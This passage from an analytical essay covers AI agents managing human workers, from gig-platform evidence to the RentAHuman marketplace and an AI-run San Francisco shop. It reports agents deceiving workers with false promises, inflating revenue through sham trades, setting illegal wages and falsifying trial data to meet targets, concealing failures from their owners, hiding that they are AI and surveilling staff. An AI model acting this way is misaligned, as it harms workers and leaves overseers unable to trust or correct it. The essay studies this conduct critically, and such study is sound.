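A study that compares employed couriers under a human dispatcher with gig couriers finds 5 more injuries per 100 among the gig couriers. The software accounts for only 1 of the 5 and pay per delivery for the other 4, so banning the software would leave most of the problem in place. But the two causes could also reinforce each other. If couriers with both the software and pay per delivery had 14 injuries per 100 instead of 9, tight deadlines would be dangerous mainly for people who lose money by missing them. A study of hourly employees would then find little harm from software that was hurting many gig workers.

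Evidence from ordinary firms helps with the first problem. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) describes how algorithmic management has spread from platforms to logistics, retail and healthcare. Workers in these sectors also report more distress when software manages them more closely, so a gig contract is probably not necessary for the harm. The mid-level managers in the OECD survey described earlier said the tools often improved their decisions, but worried about unclear accountability, logic they couldn't follow and poor protection of workers' health. Most of them managed ordinary employees, so these concerns are not just about gig contracts, though they are managers' opinions rather than measurements of harm.

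There is less evidence about the effect of the contract alone. In the Brisbane study, contractors paid per delivery were more likely to have a phone visible while riding than delivery riders employed by the hour. This suggests that the type of contract affects safety within the same job, although a visible phone is only an indirect measure of safety. New York offers a possible test of whether pay affects injuries. Couriers there earned an estimated $4.03 an hour before tips until the city introduced a minimum of $17.96. If injuries per hour fell afterwards while the apps kept the same deadlines, low pay would have been part of the cause.

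Some of the harm may come from close supervision of any kind, whether by an app or a person. VoxChina's *Money or Monitoring* describes a study in which people did extra monitoring of Chinese workers. The workers got better evaluations from their managers, probably because the monitors gave specific feedback, but were also more likely to quit. Software can monitor everyone all the time at little extra cost, so a company that adopts it is likely to monitor more.

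### How strong is the evidence for each harm?

The evidence is strongest for injuries, because they are easier to verify than feelings and city-wide accident data support workers' own reports. It is next strongest for loss of privacy, because both experiments and surveys have found that workers object to monitoring, though reluctance to be monitored is a milder harm than injury. The evidence on stress is consistent enough to take seriously, but much of it comes from workers' own reports at a single point in time. The evidence is weaker for insecurity from deactivation, because the surveys lack a comparison with ordinary employees, and weakest for isolation, because the research has neither a comparison group nor a clear measure of the size of the harm.

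The order changes if the harms are ranked by how strong the evidence is that the software itself causes them. Privacy then comes first, because the experiments varied the monitoring while keeping the job the same. Injuries fall below it, because nobody has yet separated the effect of algorithmic deadlines from the effects of heavier traffic and pay per delivery.

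## What changes when the manager pursues a goal?

The matching and pricing algorithms of ride-hailing platforms, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) discuss in *Teaming Up with AI*, already work towards an objective. They are optimisers, programs that search for the settings that maximise a quantity such as revenue or completed trips, but they can change only the settings that engineers have connected to them. An optimiser might find that paying more for late-night trips raises revenue, but it couldn't find that a flattering message to drivers does the same unless someone had built a way to send one.

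An AI agent has far more options than a gig platform's algorithm, because it can try anything that can be done with a message, a payment or a click. The person who sets the goal doesn't list these options in advance and may not know some of them exist.

### How a profit goal leads to a false promise

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to maximize profit from a day's parcel deliveries. Each on-time parcel is worth $10. The agent can treat the couriers in three ways.

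| Option | Parcels on time | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pay | 80 | $800 | $500 | $300 |
| Higher pay | 95 | $950 | $600 | $350 |
| Standard pay and a false promise of future work | 95 | $950 | $500 | $450 |

An optimiser that controls only pay would compare the first two rows and choose higher pay. The AI agent can also write to the couriers, so it can choose the false promise, which earns $100 more. The goal doesn't mention deception, but the agent would choose it just by ranking its options by profit, even with no ill will towards the couriers.

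The extra $100 is what the couriers would have received for the same work if pay had been higher. The lie therefore creates no more value than the best honest option, and only moves money from the couriers to the company.

A penalty can make lying less profitable than raising pay. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone detects the lie, and the company then pays a penalty *P*, the expected profit from lying is $450 − 0.1*P*. This is less than the $350 from higher pay only if *P* exceeds $1,000, which is ten times the $100 gained by lying. If couriers have no easy way to complain and the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $5,000.

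The penalty also has to affect how well the agent meets its goal. A fine that reaches the company six months later has no effect on an agent whose goal is today's profit. Losing the couriers' trust also has no effect if the agent can hire different people tomorrow.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of over 1,500 test cases, varies four conditions that might lead an agent to deceive: pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict between goals. In the parcel example, the incentive is the $100 and the opportunity is the agent's freedom to write what it likes to couriers. Removing the opportunity may be easier than setting the right penalty. If the agent could send only messages that a person had approved, offering higher pay would again be its best option.

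### Rewarding only what is measured

Economists worked out the general form of this problem long before AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. In their model, the worker divides effort among the parts, and the employer sees a set of imperfect signals *x* and pays

pay = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …

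where *β* is a fixed wage and each *α* is the bonus for one signal. If no signal reflects some part of the job, no bonus can reward it. Raising the bonuses for the other parts then makes matters worse, because they compete for the same time and attention. A factory that pays by the piece, for example, may get more pieces of lower quality.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that when important parts of a job are hard to measure, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even if the employer has a good measure of output. They also concluded that restrictions on what workers may do can replace incentives, and that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

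In the parcel example, the agent's score includes on-time deliveries and wages but not whether its promises are true. The model gives a company reason to assign the agent a modest task, such as running deliveries at standard pay and reporting any problems, instead of telling it to maximise profit. It also gives the company reason to let the agent plan routes, which are easy to check, and have a person make promises and settle disputes.

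For AI agents, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen instead recommend payment by results. They cite guidance in which Amazon suggests paying an AI recruitment service one sum for each candidate it screens successfully and another for each successful hire. This would discourage a provider from saving money by using a weaker model. But a count of hires doesn't show whether the agent described the jobs honestly, so a contract that rewards only hires could encourage false promises.

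*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the 1991 model directly to AI agents. Wang and Huang assume that an agent responds partly to what its evaluators score, a share they call *λ*, and partly to what its principal values. A quality that the principal values but nobody scores then gets only 1 − *λ* of its proper weight.

Suppose punctuality and honesty matter equally, evaluators score only punctuality, and *λ* is one half. Honesty then has half the weight of punctuality. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into punctuality and 20 per cent into honesty, although an even split would serve the principal best. Compared with an even split, total value is only about 5 per cent lower, but honesty is 37 per cent lower, so a principal who looks at overall results could easily miss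 the problem.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools, because evaluators have to check both each tool alone and how the tools work together. If every pair of tools can interact, there are at least 15 things to check with 5 tools and at least 210 with 20. A company that checks two things per tool would cover 10 of the 15 but only 40 of the 210.

They call this distortion inevitable, but its size depends on *λ*. Training that gives an agent a strong habit of honesty would bring *λ* close to zero and make the distortion small. The proof can't show how large *λ* is in any real system.

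### Tactics nobody specified

In several experiments, agents found harmful tactics that nobody had suggested. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran six firms in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers told two rival roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced, and said that only revenue counted. One agent, running on the model GPT-6 Astra, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm could then record $30,000 of revenue, though neither would have gained anything.

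When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they made this kind of trade in all three runs. Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct in the main experiment, where agents tried to maximise profit but had no target to meet.

The same pressure can affect wages. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) had eight models set wages for 30 rounds while a cost target became stricter every ten. The legal minimum was 2,320 yuan, but the target for the last ten rounds was 2,200, so no agent could meet it legally. Five models then set illegal wages in 47 to 100 per cent of their decisions. No model did so in a comparison where the target never changed. The stricter target therefore caused the violations, although a target that nobody can meet lawfully is an extreme test.

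The same researchers also tested whether agents broke rules because someone asked them to. In one investment task, all eight models refused an explicit request to put more money into an asset than the rules allowed. When the models had only a target for returns, two broke the limit in over 90 per cent of cases. This was unusual, since across the benchmark most models broke rules more often when explicitly asked to than when given a target. But it shows that a model can refuse an instruction to break a rule and still choose to break it when given only a target.

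### Persuasion and hidden purposes

Gig platforms mostly influence workers through prices, ratings and standard notifications. An AI agent can write a different message to each person and change its approach after each reply. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes a speculative scenario in which a system reads a person's expression, posture and breathing and adjusts its sales pitch to match. An agent that hires people by text message could do a simpler version of this. If a courier mentions that rent is due, the agent could stress fast payment, and if she sounds lonely, it could stress how much the team needs her.

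*ElecTwit* (2026) cites an experiment based on the party game Among Us, in which every language model tested used most of the persuasive tactics the researchers were looking for. Larger models did not necessarily persuade more often. A game between models is weak evidence about couriers, who can compare an agent's words with what it pays them.

An AI agent could also hide a job's purpose by dividing the job among several people. *The Shadow Boss* (Lee, 2026) explores this in eight imagined scenarios about workers whose augmented-reality glasses display instructions over what they see. In one, a logistics system offers a pedestrian $2.10 to pick up a package, carry it 200 metres and leave it on a bench. She never learns who sent it, who will receive it or what is inside. In another, a lobbying group's system pays thousands of people $100 each to stand in a certain place in a blue shirt, then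 presents them as supporters of a bill.

These scenarios describe a plausible incentive, but they are not evidence that any agent has done this. A person might stand in a square for $20 but want $200 to attend a rally for a cause she opposes, so an agent that minimises costs can save money by not telling her the purpose. Dividing work into small tasks also has ordinary benefits, such as speed, so workers can't infer a bad purpose from a vague request. Uber once hid trip destinations from drivers, but the drivers still knew they were driving a passenger somewhere.

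### Adaptation, memory and identical copies

Workers could game platforms because the rules stayed the same long enough to learn. An AI agent that notices the same photograph in two reports can ask for a different angle that afternoon, without waiting for engineers to update an app. *CoffeeBench* shows how quickly such agents can adapt, although its agents were gaming the rules rather than enforcing them. When Sugiura and colleagues changed the accounting so that inflated trades no longer raised profits, two GPT-6 Astra agents began to influence the market price that the new accounting relied on.

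Adaptation depends on memory, and agents' memory is unreliable in ways that a platform's database is not. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In *CoffeeBench*, an agent close to its limit wrote a summary of its history and continued from it. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, warns that agents lose information when they hand work over, and that they treat compressed summaries as authoritative. Suppose an agent agrees on Monday to let a courier finish early on Friday, but its summary on Wednesday leaves this out. On Friday it may mark her down for leaving, and the summary it consults will not show that she had permission.

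A company can also run many copies of one model, which are likely to make the same mistakes. If three human managers at different firms each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three reject her is 0.1 per cent. If the firms instead use copies of one model with the same error rate, and the copies always reach the same answer, the chance is 10 per cent, because applying to the other two firms doesn't help her.

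A second copy is a poor check on the first for the same reason. Liu's theory likewise implies that adding agents to a debate will help little unless they draw on independent models, tools or evidence.

Copies of a model may also cooperate too readily, as the two GPT-6 Astra roasters did. But in that experiment, a partner's readiness to cooperate mattered more than whether it was a copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a different model, accepted GPT-6 Astra's inflated trades just as often as the copy did, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 never accepted them.

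### Are platforms and human managers any different?

One objection is that platforms already pursue goals by any means available. Uber's software could not invent dynamic pay or status tiers, but Uber's staff could, and the company as a whole searched for profitable tactics much as an AI agent would.

This is largely right, and it is a good reason to expect the gig-work findings to apply to agents. But fewer people have to take part when the manager is an agent. Before a platform can send false promises to couriers, someone has to propose the idea and someone has to build it, and others may object or leave a record. An AI agent can think of the promise and send it within seconds, and its owner may never hear about it.

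Human managers pursue goals too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. A delivery supervisor with a bonus for punctuality would have the same three options as the agent in the parcel example, and some supervisors would lie. For this kind of misconduct, a supervisor with a bonus is a better comparison than dispatch software, which can't make promises.

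A supervisor has reasons for restraint that an agent may lack, such as shame, fear of dismissal and having to see the same couriers tomorrow. But an agent can leave a complete written record of what it told everyone, while a supervisor's spoken promise leaves none. The benchmarks can't show whether agents or supervisors deceive more, because they compare models with one another, not with people under the same pressure.

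### Will a trained agent refuse to deceive?

The parcel example assumes an agent that responds only to profit. But developers also train models to be honest and obey the law, and some models do refuse to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule would help them reach a target. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in its 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 broke them in 62.8 per cent of its runs. Most models broke rules in at least 25 per cent of runs.

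In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but the database contained only 30. Its instructions told it to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria. The model Minimax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of the 25 ineligible patients and described this as correcting the data. The researchers deliberately left such loopholes open, so these percentages compare how models behave when a loophole is available and do not predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

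An agent may also refuse to break some rules but not others. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 never paid below the minimum wage, but both broke the investment limit in at least 90 per cent of decisions once their target for returns became too high to meet lawfully. An agent that passes a test on wages might still make false promises. A company also can't count on newer models to be safer. Li and colleagues compared current models with their predecessors and found that violations had become more common in four product families and less common in five.

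Simple instructions can help. In *CoffeeBench*, adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the inflated trades, and the agents tried legitimate methods such as selling below cost. But the clinical-trial agent had a clear instruction and ignored it. A company can specifically prohibit only the tactics it anticipates, and the agent may find one that nobody has considered.

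Training therefore makes the false promise less likely, though how much less varies greatly between models. The predictions below describe what an agent's goal and tools encourage it to do, and a well-trained agent may resist some of these pressures.

### Five predictions

1. Workers will still lack important information, and so will the principal. An agent that minimises costs gains by hiding facts that would lead people to refuse work or ask for more money, just as platforms did. The new element is that the agent also reports to its owner. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, and found that they typically guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files without saying so. Telling them not to helped only a little. The owner can't check everything either, because agents work faster than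 people can audit them, a problem that MIT Sloan calls the "Measurability Gap" in an article on research by Catalini. Agents that gave workers and owners the same full record would count against this prediction.

2. Workers will game fixed rules less and talk the manager round more. Gaming depends on stable rules, which an agent can change, while persuasion depends on a manager that responds to language, which dispatch software does not. The direct evidence is thin. In a design workshop described in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a participant wrote a story about a worker who learns the goals of an AI manager called Georgebot and uses them to get more funds for his team. If many agents run on the same model, an argument that works on one may work on the others, and workers' forums could spread it as they once spread tips about surge pricing.

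3. Pay offers will become personal. A platform needs a lot of data to estimate the least that a driver would accept, but an agent can also ask questions, make a low offer and see how the person responds. It can hold thousands of these negotiations at once. It may also use information that it shouldn't. In the benchmark by Ling and colleagues, every model sometimes used personal data beyond what the task allowed, in 18 to 42 per cent of the relevant decisions. Personal offers are less likely where an agent has to advertise one price to everyone.

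4. Costs that the goal leaves out will fall on workers. Waiting time, travel, risk and broken promises don't reduce the agent's score unless someone includes them. In *CoffeeBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part in fraud but bargained so hard that it paid farmers about $4 a kilogram when other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues consider its advantage largely a transfer from the farms. Honesty alone is therefore no protection against this. Workers who know about a cost in advance can ask for more pay or refuse, so the effect should be greatest for costs they discover only after accepting a task.

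5. Blame will fall on the nearest person. Nobody can fine or dismiss an AI agent in any way that matters to it, and its owner may not know what it asked for. The worker is visible and did the act. Lee uses the term "moral crumple zone", from earlier research by Elish, for a person who takes the blame for a system that they barely controlled. In one of Lee's scenarios, a handyman follows instructions to inspect a house, and the police find him there while the agent that sent him has disconnected. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the same chain of delegation, from a human user to an AI agent to a hired worker. The risk to the worker should be greatest when the agent has split a job into parts, because someone who knows only one part can't easily explain whose purpose it served.

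## What happens on a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people?

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks that need a body, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. Two studies of its public listings, along with reporters' attempts to find work there, allow a first comparison of the predictions with a real market. They also raise the question of how many of its customers are actually AI agents.

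### From listing to payment

A developer first connects an agent to the site through either an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*). The agent can then search workers' profiles by location and hourly rate. If one person clearly fits, it can message them directly. Otherwise it posts a listing, which the site calls a bounty, and chooses among the people who apply.

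The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker uploads proof and the customer or agent approves it, then pays the worker and keeps a cut. An agent could run the entire shelf-photograph job described earlier this way. But people can also post tasks through an ordinary web page, and they can choose a worker themselves or let their agent choose, according to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the site's homepage in December 2026.

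Workers can list their location, skills and rate for free, or pay $9.99 a month for a verified account. Job listings state the task and the price, which is more than Uber drivers knew before accepting a trip in 2015, but they don't have to state the purpose. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that paid €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did it, though the listing never explained why. Lee imagined AI agents giving people unexplained errands like this, but a person could just as easily have posted this one.

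Some people can sign up but can't work because of where they live. In JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer describes learning during registration that bounties were not available in Iran. Receiving payment is hardest for people in countries with weak or sanctioned banks, who may also have the most to gain from foreign customers.

### Many profiles, few completed tasks

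RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, but that figure is a poor measure of how many people work there. A researcher who downloaded about 500,000 profiles in February found that over 400,000 were duplicates and that every profile showed zero bookings, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a company blog post that summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit.

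In March, Tani gave Becher a very different figure of more than 5,500 completed jobs. The bookings count may have covered only direct hires, not listings that people applied for, which would explain part of the gap. People have certainly completed some tasks, including the one in Porto. But the founders have not published records to support the 5,500 figure, and the December homepage doesn't list the number of completed tasks.

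The number of listings is also easy to overestimate. Becher reported 590,000 workers and 11,300 active listings, or about 50 workers for each listing. On 20 February the homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, could retrieve only 303 listings, which had 12,049 places for workers between them. A listing for 500 people to follow a social media account apparently counted as 500 bounties. If the site counted the same way in March, there were far fewer than 11,300 separate listings.

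The 303 listings are the basis of the first study of the site, but several of its totals conflict:

| Total | Lower figure in the paper | Higher figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 29,953 | 50,953 |
| Filled places | about 96 (0.8% of places) | 295 (2.4% of places) |
| Listings involving abuse | 35 | 51 |

The lower figure for applications is probably right, because it matches the sum of the figures for the separate posting channels. According to the text, 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, but only 85 had a status of assigned, completed or partially filled, so the 295 seems to be a count of places rather than listings.

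Depending on which of these totals are used, between about one in 100 and one in 530 applications had led to a filled place by the day the researchers collected the data. At the median price of $25, an application would have been worth 5 to 25 cents on average. The real value was probably lower, because most of the 295 filled places were in listings that were mostly cheap social media campaigns.

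### Who posted the listings?

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each listing reached the site because the server gave posters a different kind of ID for each channel. People posted 204 listings through the web page, while 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP are programmatic channels, which let software post without anyone filling in a form. Together they accounted for 32.7 per cent of the listings.

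That share is a minimum for automated posting, since software can also post through the web page, but it is not an estimate of how many listings AI agents decided to post. A person could write 20 job advertisements and upload them with a short script, or dictate one to a chatbot connected to the site.

The timing of posts suggests that software was submitting them. About 42 per cent of consecutive programmatic posts came less than a minute apart, compared with 17 per cent of posts made through the web page. One MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Another system posted at least seven listings asking workers to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to an address that led back to the poster's computer. But a simple script would leave the same traces as an agent pursuing a goal.

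A few listings look more like an agent's own decisions. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant may have been outsourcing parts of its work, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." But people can write in an AI's voice or tell a model what to post, and the researchers could not rule out a person behind any of these accounts.

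Workers had even less information about who was hiring. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including, by the paper's count, every listing posted through the API or MCP, so workers could learn almost nothing from the label "human". One of the paper's case studies slightly contradicts that count, because it describes a bot labelled "other" that another table lists among the API accounts.

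This fits the prediction that workers will lack important information, but for a different reason. The site's label hid by default that a poster was an agent, so no agent had to decide to hide it. Fixing this is simpler than retraining an agent, because the site already records which channel each post came through and could show that to workers. Workers still wouldn't know who was behind the post, and it is not yet settled in law who the hiring party is when an agent makes the offer.

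The listings give little support to the prediction that pay will be tailored to each worker. Most advertised a fixed price, and more than a third paid under $10. The $25 median is per worker and excludes two joke listings that offered around a million dollars. An agent that messages workers directly could still offer each one different pay, but those conversations are private.

### Abuse and unpaid work

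Some listings were requests for help with fraud or deception. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted these into six kinds: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about people or places, fake social media engagement, bypassing login checks, and abuse of referral bonuses. The requests for referral bonus abuse came entirely through programmatic channels, but those for account fraud and impersonation also came through the web page.

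The 35 or 51 abusive listings amount to 12 or 17 per cent of the total. Earlier research cited in the paper found that about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace, involved abuse. The two studies defined abuse differently, so the figures do not show that RentAHuman was safer, but they give no reason to think that a market attracts more abuse because AI agents can use it. The speed at which software can recruit many people for such work may be new.

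Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, based on features such as keywords, low prices and large numbers of places. The rules flagged 51 abusive listings and one harmless one. They would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these ones, and posters could change their wording to avoid the rules. Even so, some of the abuse was crude enough for a keyword filter to catch.

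Workers also risked doing tasks without being paid. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page, and submitted a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid. Escrow did not help, because the customer got the follow before owing anything.

The researchers suspect that this is widespread, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no filled places. That inference is weak, since customers could also have closed listings they no longer needed or hired someone elsewhere. A single test also can't show how often people go unpaid. But the gap in the escrow system exists whether the customer is a person or an agent.

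### The cost of proving the work

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studies proof burden, its term for what workers must reveal or do so that a customer can check a task. A customer might want a photograph, the worker's identity or a post from the worker's own social media account, none of which is visible in the price.

YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that asked someone to do a task. Two people independently checked each listing for 13 features, and a third resolved their disagreements. Of the 779 listings, 48.5 per cent required physical action, 37.1 per cent asked for a photo, 30.9 per cent for proof of identity and 26.6 per cent for video. About a fifth required repeated checks, such as sending evidence on several days.

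The paper also scores each listing from 0 to 5. A request for a photo alone scores 2, or 3 if the worker has to go somewhere to take it. If the second request also asks for video, it scores 5, because video starts at 3, asking for more than one kind of evidence adds a point, and combining physical action with proof adds another. Any request for proof of identity scores at least 4.

By this measure, 438 of the 779 listings (56.2 per cent) had a heavy proof burden, meaning a score of 4 or 5. This doesn't show that customers demanded more proof than they needed, because the study could not separate proof from the work itself. If the task is to photograph a shop, the photograph is both. The study also did not ask workers what they minded, so YeckehZaare treats the score as a rough summary and the list of 13 features as the more useful result. The 438 listings contained 154 different combinations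 of those features.

The principal-agent problem would lead us to expect heavy demands for proof when a customer hires a stranger with no reputation. This applies to human customers as much as to AI agents, and the study found no clear difference between the two groups. The burden of proof was heavy in 58.3 per cent of listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot and in 55.9 per cent of those labelled human.

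### Do agents ask for different things?

YeckehZaare found a difference when looking at three features together. Of the 72 listings labelled agent or bot, 54 (75.0 per cent) required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3 per cent of the 676 listings labelled human.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis, for several reasons. YeckehZaare chose the three features after seeing the data, and a researcher who can choose among 13 features is likely to find some group that differs by chance. The site or its users assigned the labels, and the public data could not verify them. The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for half the listings. Without that name, the share of agent-labelled listings that required repeated checks fell from 38.9 per cent to 8.3 per cent, below the share for human-labelled ones. The three-feature difference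 remained, but 20 names are a small sample of posters.

The agent-labelled and human-labelled listings also differed in the kinds of work they offered. Research fieldwork, which usually involves travel, made up 41.7 per cent of the agent-labelled listings and 7.8 per cent of the human-labelled ones. All 30 agent-labelled fieldwork listings had at least one of the three features. Of the other 42 agent-labelled listings, 24 (57 per cent) did, which is close to the overall share for human-labelled listings. Comparing listings within each category of work still suggested that the agent-labelled ones had these features more often, but with fieldwork excluded, the result was too imprecise to rule out there being no difference.

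Agents may have posted more jobs that require going outside, which is what the site was built for. A better test would compare the proof that people and agents ask for when they request the same task.

The labels could also have made the two groups look more alike than they were. In February the site had labelled listings posted by software as human. If it was still doing so in May, the human group included some agents.

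### Reporters who tried to earn money

The reporter Reece Rogers spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), he compared it to a bare-bones version of Fiverr or Upwork. No agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour, so he started applying for listings. One offered $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it, but nobody replied to him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

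An agent called Adi then offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When Rogers hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours, plus an email. An agent needs almost no resources to send another message, whereas a human recruiter would have to spend time on each one. But Becher notes that Rogers found people closely managing some of the supposedly autonomous bots, so a founder may have been responsible for the repeated messages.

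The last job was to put up flyers for 50 cents each. Rogers took a taxi to collect them, the contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready. If the taxi cost $15, Rogers would have had to put up 30 flyers to recover the fare. This fits the prediction that workers hired by agents will bear costs outside the listed price, though a disorganised human customer would have had the same effect.

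Rogers found that every task was advertising for an AI startup. Other reports from the first weeks are similar. Futurism's *Liberation Day* found that people had rushed to the site but there were no agents in sight, and that the usual job later became holding signs in public. An AI engineer found "a few legit things" among a lot of spam, according to The Debrief's *AI meatspace*. Most of these accounts date from February, the site's first month, so they are a poor guide to what it becomes.

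### Are AI agents doing the hiring?

In October 2026, someone stood in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Pérez Colomé reports that Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site, had offered the $70 fee. According to Artificial Studio's summary, a Die Zeit investigation found three people who said that a bot called Memeothy had hired them. All three had approached the bot themselves on the social network X, and its slow replies to the newspaper suggested that a person was involved in this case too.

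Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The labels are consistent with his account. In May, 676 of the 779 listings had a human label and 72 (about 9 per cent) had an agent or bot label. In February, 32.7 per cent of listings came through programmatic channels, but the two percentages measure different things, so they can't show that agents' share fell between the studies. Within February, the programmatic share fell from roughly 39 per cent in the site's busy launch week to 24 per cent afterwards, which suggests that some early posts came from developers trying out a new tool.

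Neither percentage is a direct answer to the question, because agents can be involved to very different degrees. Suppose a company wants 50 photographs of shopfronts. An employee could write the listing and have an agent just post it. Or the employee could ask the agent to find out which shops are still open, and the agent might decide to hire people, set the pay and judge the photographs. Either case would appear as one programmatic listing. Only the second tests the predictions about agents that choose their own means to a goal, and no public record shows how many listings are like it.

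The company's plans combine work managed by AI with work that human customers may order. *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, a startup investor that backs the company, lists a team of three and describes trials such as an AI-managed laundromat, along with data collection for AI and robotics firms. The customer for that data may well be a company that wants recordings of people doing household chores. The services on the RentAHuman homepage in December, including sign campaigns, user tests and design comparisons, would suit human customers as well as agents.

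Rival sites have attracted even less work. When YeckehZaare searched two of them in May, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. Agents may not yet have much use for human workers, or their owners may prefer established job sites, where neither study would have found their listings. A San Francisco shop where an AI agent managed human staff gives a closer view of an agent directing people.

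## What happened when an AI agent ran a shop with human staff?

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. An AI agent called Luna has managed it since April 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate card, internet access and a $100,000 budget. Luna's instructions were to open a shop and turn a profit, although the lab's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the shop to make much money (SFist, 2026). When the shop opened, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

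On RentAHuman, it was rarely clear whether an agent or a person had made a decision. At Andon Market, Luna decided many things itself, including the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post under Luna's name, lists decisions from one week that no human approved first, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to employees' schedules. The shop is therefore a more direct, though very small, test of the predictions about goal-driven managers.

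### Hiring without mentioning the AI

Luna's first workers were contractors. It found painters on Yelp, according to the lab's launch post, which Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes. It once tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with an alphabetical menu of locations.

Luna advertised for permanent staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

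Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because mentioning it would confuse candidates and probably put good ones off. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, describes the omission as Luna's own choice.

This is good evidence for the prediction that agents will withhold facts that might lead people to refuse work. Uber hid destinations for a similar reason, but there a person had to decide to do it. The omission probably did less harm at the shop, because a new employee would soon find out who the manager was and could then leave. It would matter more to someone who had given up another job to take this one.

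Luna also made false statements about its own actions, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident database that draws on an NBC News report. The entry doesn't establish how often this happened, but even occasional false statements are a problem for an owner who relies on the agent's reports. In a milder example, Luna wrote in its blog post that if the shop fails, "it's my failure", although Andon Labs holds the lease and would bear the loss.

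The same OECD entry raises concerns about the staff's privacy, because Luna monitored them. It had access to the shop's security cameras, as well as email and a phone line.

### A manager who was hard to reach

Luna's scheduling failed almost at once. SFist reported that Luna had forgotten to schedule any staff, while The Next Web reported that it lost the rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. Either way, the staff faced a last-minute request because of Luna's mistake.

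Employees also had little authority to act without Luna. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something. Customers place orders by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take payment. The visitors exchanged emails with the shop for about two weeks, and the mugs they bought arrived broken.

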